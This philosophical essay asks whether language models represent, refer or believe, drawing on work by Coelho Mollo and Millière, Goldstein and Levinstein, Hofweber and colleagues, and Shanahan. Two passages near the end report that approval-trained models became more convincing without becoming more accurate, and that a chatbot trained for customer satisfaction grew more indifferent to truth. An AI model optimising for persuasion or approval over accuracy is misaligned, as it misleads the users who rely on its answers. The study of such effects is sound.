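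The most influential explanation of misrepresentation borrows the idea of a function from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept past animals alive long enough to reproduce and so explains why there are still hearts. A heart that stops pumping is therefore defective, but one that pumps silently is not. Similarly, some neurons in the visual part of the brain fire when there is an edge in view, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. In a well-known illusion, they fire at the sides of a triangle that isn't there. On this account, that is a misrepresentation because the neurons have failed to perform their function.

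On this theory, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, exists because carrying the information was useful, and guides what the system does. The second condition is the difficult one for language models. A base model's states seem to exist because they helped to predict the next token. If a document says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a state that made "Sydney" more likely has served its function, even though the claim is false.

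### Feedback as the missing history

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that human feedback can supply the right kind of history. It starts from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's puzzle about learning Chinese using just a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which each definition leads only to more symbols. A language model works with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but it seems to have the same problem.

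Adding pictures doesn't automatically connect a model's words to the world, because linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog connects one representation to another. The model needs a link to dogs themselves, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this link is needed but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Their argument goes as follows:

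1. A state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about it and if evolution, learning or training kept the state for that reason.
2. Language models carry such information indirectly. People write about enriched uranium because of what it is like, and models learn from what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and their words still refer to it.
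3. Text prediction seems to provide the wrong history, because success in it means matching text.
4. Preference training can change what counts as success. Suppose judges rank answers purely by how true they are, and DPO makes the truer answers more likely. The internal states that help to produce those answers then survive because they carry information about the facts.
5. Those states therefore have the function of tracking the facts, and the sentences they help to produce are about the world whether or not anyone interprets them.

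A model that often hallucinates can still have states whose function is to track the facts, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands language or has any conception of truth.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a fairly marginal procedure like RLHF determined whether a language model's words have meaning, since RLHF isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning. Many simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a system could produce impressive output without having such states.

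That answers Grindrod, but one of their own thought experiments shows a drawback. Two models have the same parameters, but one went through pretraining and preference training, while the other got there by pretraining alone, through an extraordinary coincidence. They would give the same answers with the same internal activity, yet the states that get their meaning from preference training in the first model would lack that meaning in the second. No probe could detect this difference, because it lies entirely in the models' histories. Someone who accepts the theory for hearts may accept this too, but then the meaning that feedback confers makes no further difference to how truthful a model is.

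### What prediction might select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also give a more cautious argument about pretraining alone. There are far more descriptions of situations than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situations than by memorising the descriptions.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could still use probes to read the state of the board from the model's activity. When they altered the model's record of a square, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

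A game is a favourable case because its rules determine which moves are legal, so a model can hardly predict the moves well without tracking the board. Ordinary text is much messier, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining can be enough "in limited domains". The final version of their paper appeared in February 2026, and in its abstract they maintain that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body. In a blog post about that version, they say they make the claim about pretraining "more tentatively" than the claim about feedback.

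Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They respond to critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", on the grounds that a system trained only to predict the next word can't represent the world. Representing the world, they reply, may be a good means of predicting the next word. A model that has to continue a physics textbook will do better if it has some grasp of physics. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps the traits that help animals reproduce. (Mutations are random and training adjustments aren't, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this affects whether the result has a function.)

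Goldstein and Levinstein also rely on Othello-GPT. Probes of the model misread only 1.7% of squares. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and when researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of training, the model did equally well on those games, so it can't simply have been repeating games it had seen. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention contrary evidence. Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and other models that perform well at navigation have incoherent internal maps.

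Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that none of this shows that a model has beliefs. They think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. Agents that plan a piece of software, run tests on it and revise their plans seem to come close to having such dispositions. But their goals come from the user's prompt, they usually start each session without memories of the last, and rewording a request can change what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

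### Representing without believing

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume that models represent the world and ask whether any of those representations are beliefs. Beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true. A person who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief gave them confidence in the kitchen.

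According to Hofweber and colleagues, a base model's states are supposed to make its probabilities fit the text better. The model may build a picture of the world for this purpose, and the picture may well be accurate. But a simpler, inaccurate picture that predicted the text better would be doing what it was supposed to do. Being false isn't in itself a defect in such a picture, so the picture isn't a belief.

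The same reasoning applies to consistency. People ought to avoid contradictory beliefs because the world they are trying to describe contains no contradictions. A base model learns from text in which some writers say Australia's capital is Canberra and others say it is Sydney, so a model that captures this text accurately will also be inconsistent. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as one mark of a belief, but on Hofweber and colleagues' account, there is no basis for requiring it of a base model.

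Human feedback can change this by rewarding truth. Training then shapes the model's states partly by how they contribute to true answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states can become beliefs. They say other methods could work, such as connecting the model to a camera or pretraining it on text that developers chose because it was true. They argue that pretraining on text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because whether the model's states are beliefs depends on what those states are supposed to do.

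This last distinction is hard to reconcile with the theory about hearts, because hearts acquired their function through evolution, which had no intentions. Training on true sentences adjusts a model in the same way whether or not someone chose them for their truth. If the developers' purpose is what makes the difference, a model's beliefs depend on what its developers had in mind. But if selection alone is enough, training on largely accurate text might make a model's words aim at truth without any feedback.

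A similar problem affects their main argument, that a picture of the world which serves prediction can be judged only against the text. Hearts serve a further end, reproduction, but a heart that stops pumping has failed at its job even if the animal already has young. Levinstein and Herrmann's comparison with evolution implies that the same is true of human beliefs. So the argument doesn't rule out that a base model has beliefs, but showing that it does would take more than showing that accurate states help it predict.

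Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. They ask the model whether $p$ is the case and compare the probability of assent, $as(p)$, with the probability of dissent, $ds(p)$:

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives 56% to "yes" and its equivalents, 14% to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions, the result is 80%. The formula works for any model, but on their account the result is a degree of belief only if the model has beliefs. This is awkward because preference training, which is supposed to turn the result into a degree of belief, often distorts the calibrated probabilities that prediction loss tends to produce, and so can make the result a less reliable estimate of what is true.

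### Words that come with a history

Perhaps a model's words can refer to things without any function inside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Gödel proved this, so when Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything.

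On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Luke differs from the ants because he got the name "Peano" from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell a beech from an elm but still mean beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts who can tell the difference. The text that language models learn from has this kind of history too. If a model learned Luke's sentence and repeated it, its "Peano" might refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does, even if no rater had judged the model's answers.

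Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. Their argument requires the model to belong to a community of speakers, and may also require it to have a minimal intention to use words as that community does. They leave both questions open, but warn against requiring more of a model than of a small child, who can use names successfully without any idea of what reference is.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone doesn't determine what it refers to. The history of the word "water" leads back to H₂O, but wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't help, because chemists also use the word in the presence of oxygen, and what they count as water varies with the experiment. Ostertag adds that Kripke's own account requires more than a causal chain, because each person who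 learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from.

The oxygen problem applies to people as much as to models. Something settles what people mean by "water", and a model might share it. For instance, it may be partly the inferences that people draw from the word, and language models are best at learning connections between words. The point about intentions is a stronger objection, since nobody has shown that language models have them. Ostertag accepts that if they do, or if reference does not need such intentions, nothing in principle stops a model's words from referring.

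Human feedback wouldn't obviously supply what is missing in either case. A rater who marks "Sydney" down doesn't by itself give the model an intention to use the word as other people do. But referring to something also falls well short of aiming at truth. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a base model that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has produced a false sentence about a real city, but it doesn't follow that anything in the model was supposed to get the capital right.

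### Why feedback may not be enough

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a person who correctly answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda with a simple chatbot that gives the same answer. The model inside the chatbot predicts that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words. Shanahan argues that treating this as knowledge of geography is a category mistake, because knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" does not amount to knowing a fact about the world.

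In Shanahan's view, RLHF changes this only slightly. We are still, in effect, asking the model which words are likely to come next, but only among words that raters would approve of. Shanahan also imagines training a model entirely by feedback. An astronomical number of raters would start with random strings and reward the occasional meaningful fragment. After an immensely long time, this would produce something comparable to a model trained on text. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process behind it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory implies the opposite, since it can assign different meanings to two identical models.

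On this account, a simple chatbot has no way to find out that it is wrong. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes such situations as the original setting for the word "belief". The note also corrects the common misreading that Shanahan denies there could ever be beliefs in an AI system. Shanahan asks when the word is appropriate, and thinks it becomes more so as a system gains the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a body.

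By this standard, there is more reason to attribute beliefs to an agent that runs its own program and sees it fail than to a chatbot with any amount of RLHF. So Shanahan also thinks correction matters, but it has to come from the world, and the system has to be able to respond to it while in use.

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the harsher claim that everything ChatGPT writes, including the true parts, is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. The weaker version of their charge requires only indifference to truth. The stronger version requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, and they are less sure that it applies to ChatGPT.

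A model's design doesn't show how indifferent it is to truth, though, because a system built to sound human might still depend on the facts to do so. When Liang and colleagues trained a shop's chatbot for customer satisfaction, its score on their index of indifference rose, so its claims can't have been completely unrelated to its estimates of what was true beforehand. This increase after training on approval supports Hicks, Humphries and Slater's doubts about feedback better than it supports their charge that every output is indifferent to truth.

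### Corrections from text and from raters

Prediction loss corrects a model, as human feedback does. If most documents name Canberra as Australia's capital, prediction loss pushes a model that favours Sydney towards the right answer, while raters who also think the capital is Sydney push it the other way. This weakens the case for feedback, which contrasts training a model to match text with training it to match the world.

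Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem by using judges who care only about truth and can apparently recognise it. InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness first during training. The models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on approval became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Training kept those models' states because they helped win people over, whatever the states had been tracking before. Coelho Mollo and Millière do restrict their claim to subjects on which preference training has emphasised accuracy, but that may exclude much of the RLHF that developers have done.

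Even with good raters, it is unclear what feedback selects for. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution kept this response because it helped toads catch flies. But on one leading theory, the response represents small, dark, moving objects and not flies, so a toad that snaps at a rolling pellet hasn't misperceived anything. Similarly, an internal state that helps a model please well-informed raters might represent the facts, or only what raters accept. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry about feedback but leave it for later work.

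Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided in a scientific theory. But here, what a state represents determines whether we should judge it against the truth or against raters' opinions. The same question arises for prediction, with writers in place of raters. If training a model to please mostly reliable raters is enough to make truth the standard for its states, it is hard to see why training it to predict mostly reliable writers wouldn't be.

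Base models already separate simple true statements from false ones internally before they receive any feedback, which also weakens the claim that feedback is needed. Du and colleagues found that post-training left the direction separating them almost unchanged. Feedback could give this internal state a new function, but the state had already formed during training on prediction, and the model was already using it.

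Some corrections depend much less on anyone's opinion than human ratings do. People choose the task and write the tests, but they don't decide whether a program runs or a move wins a game. Anyone who thinks that a model must be corrected by real outcomes before it can aim at truth has more reason to look for such checks than for raters.

When a base model repeats a common myth, nothing in its training makes the answer a mistake. A rater who knows the myth is false can make it one, but so can an accurate answer key.
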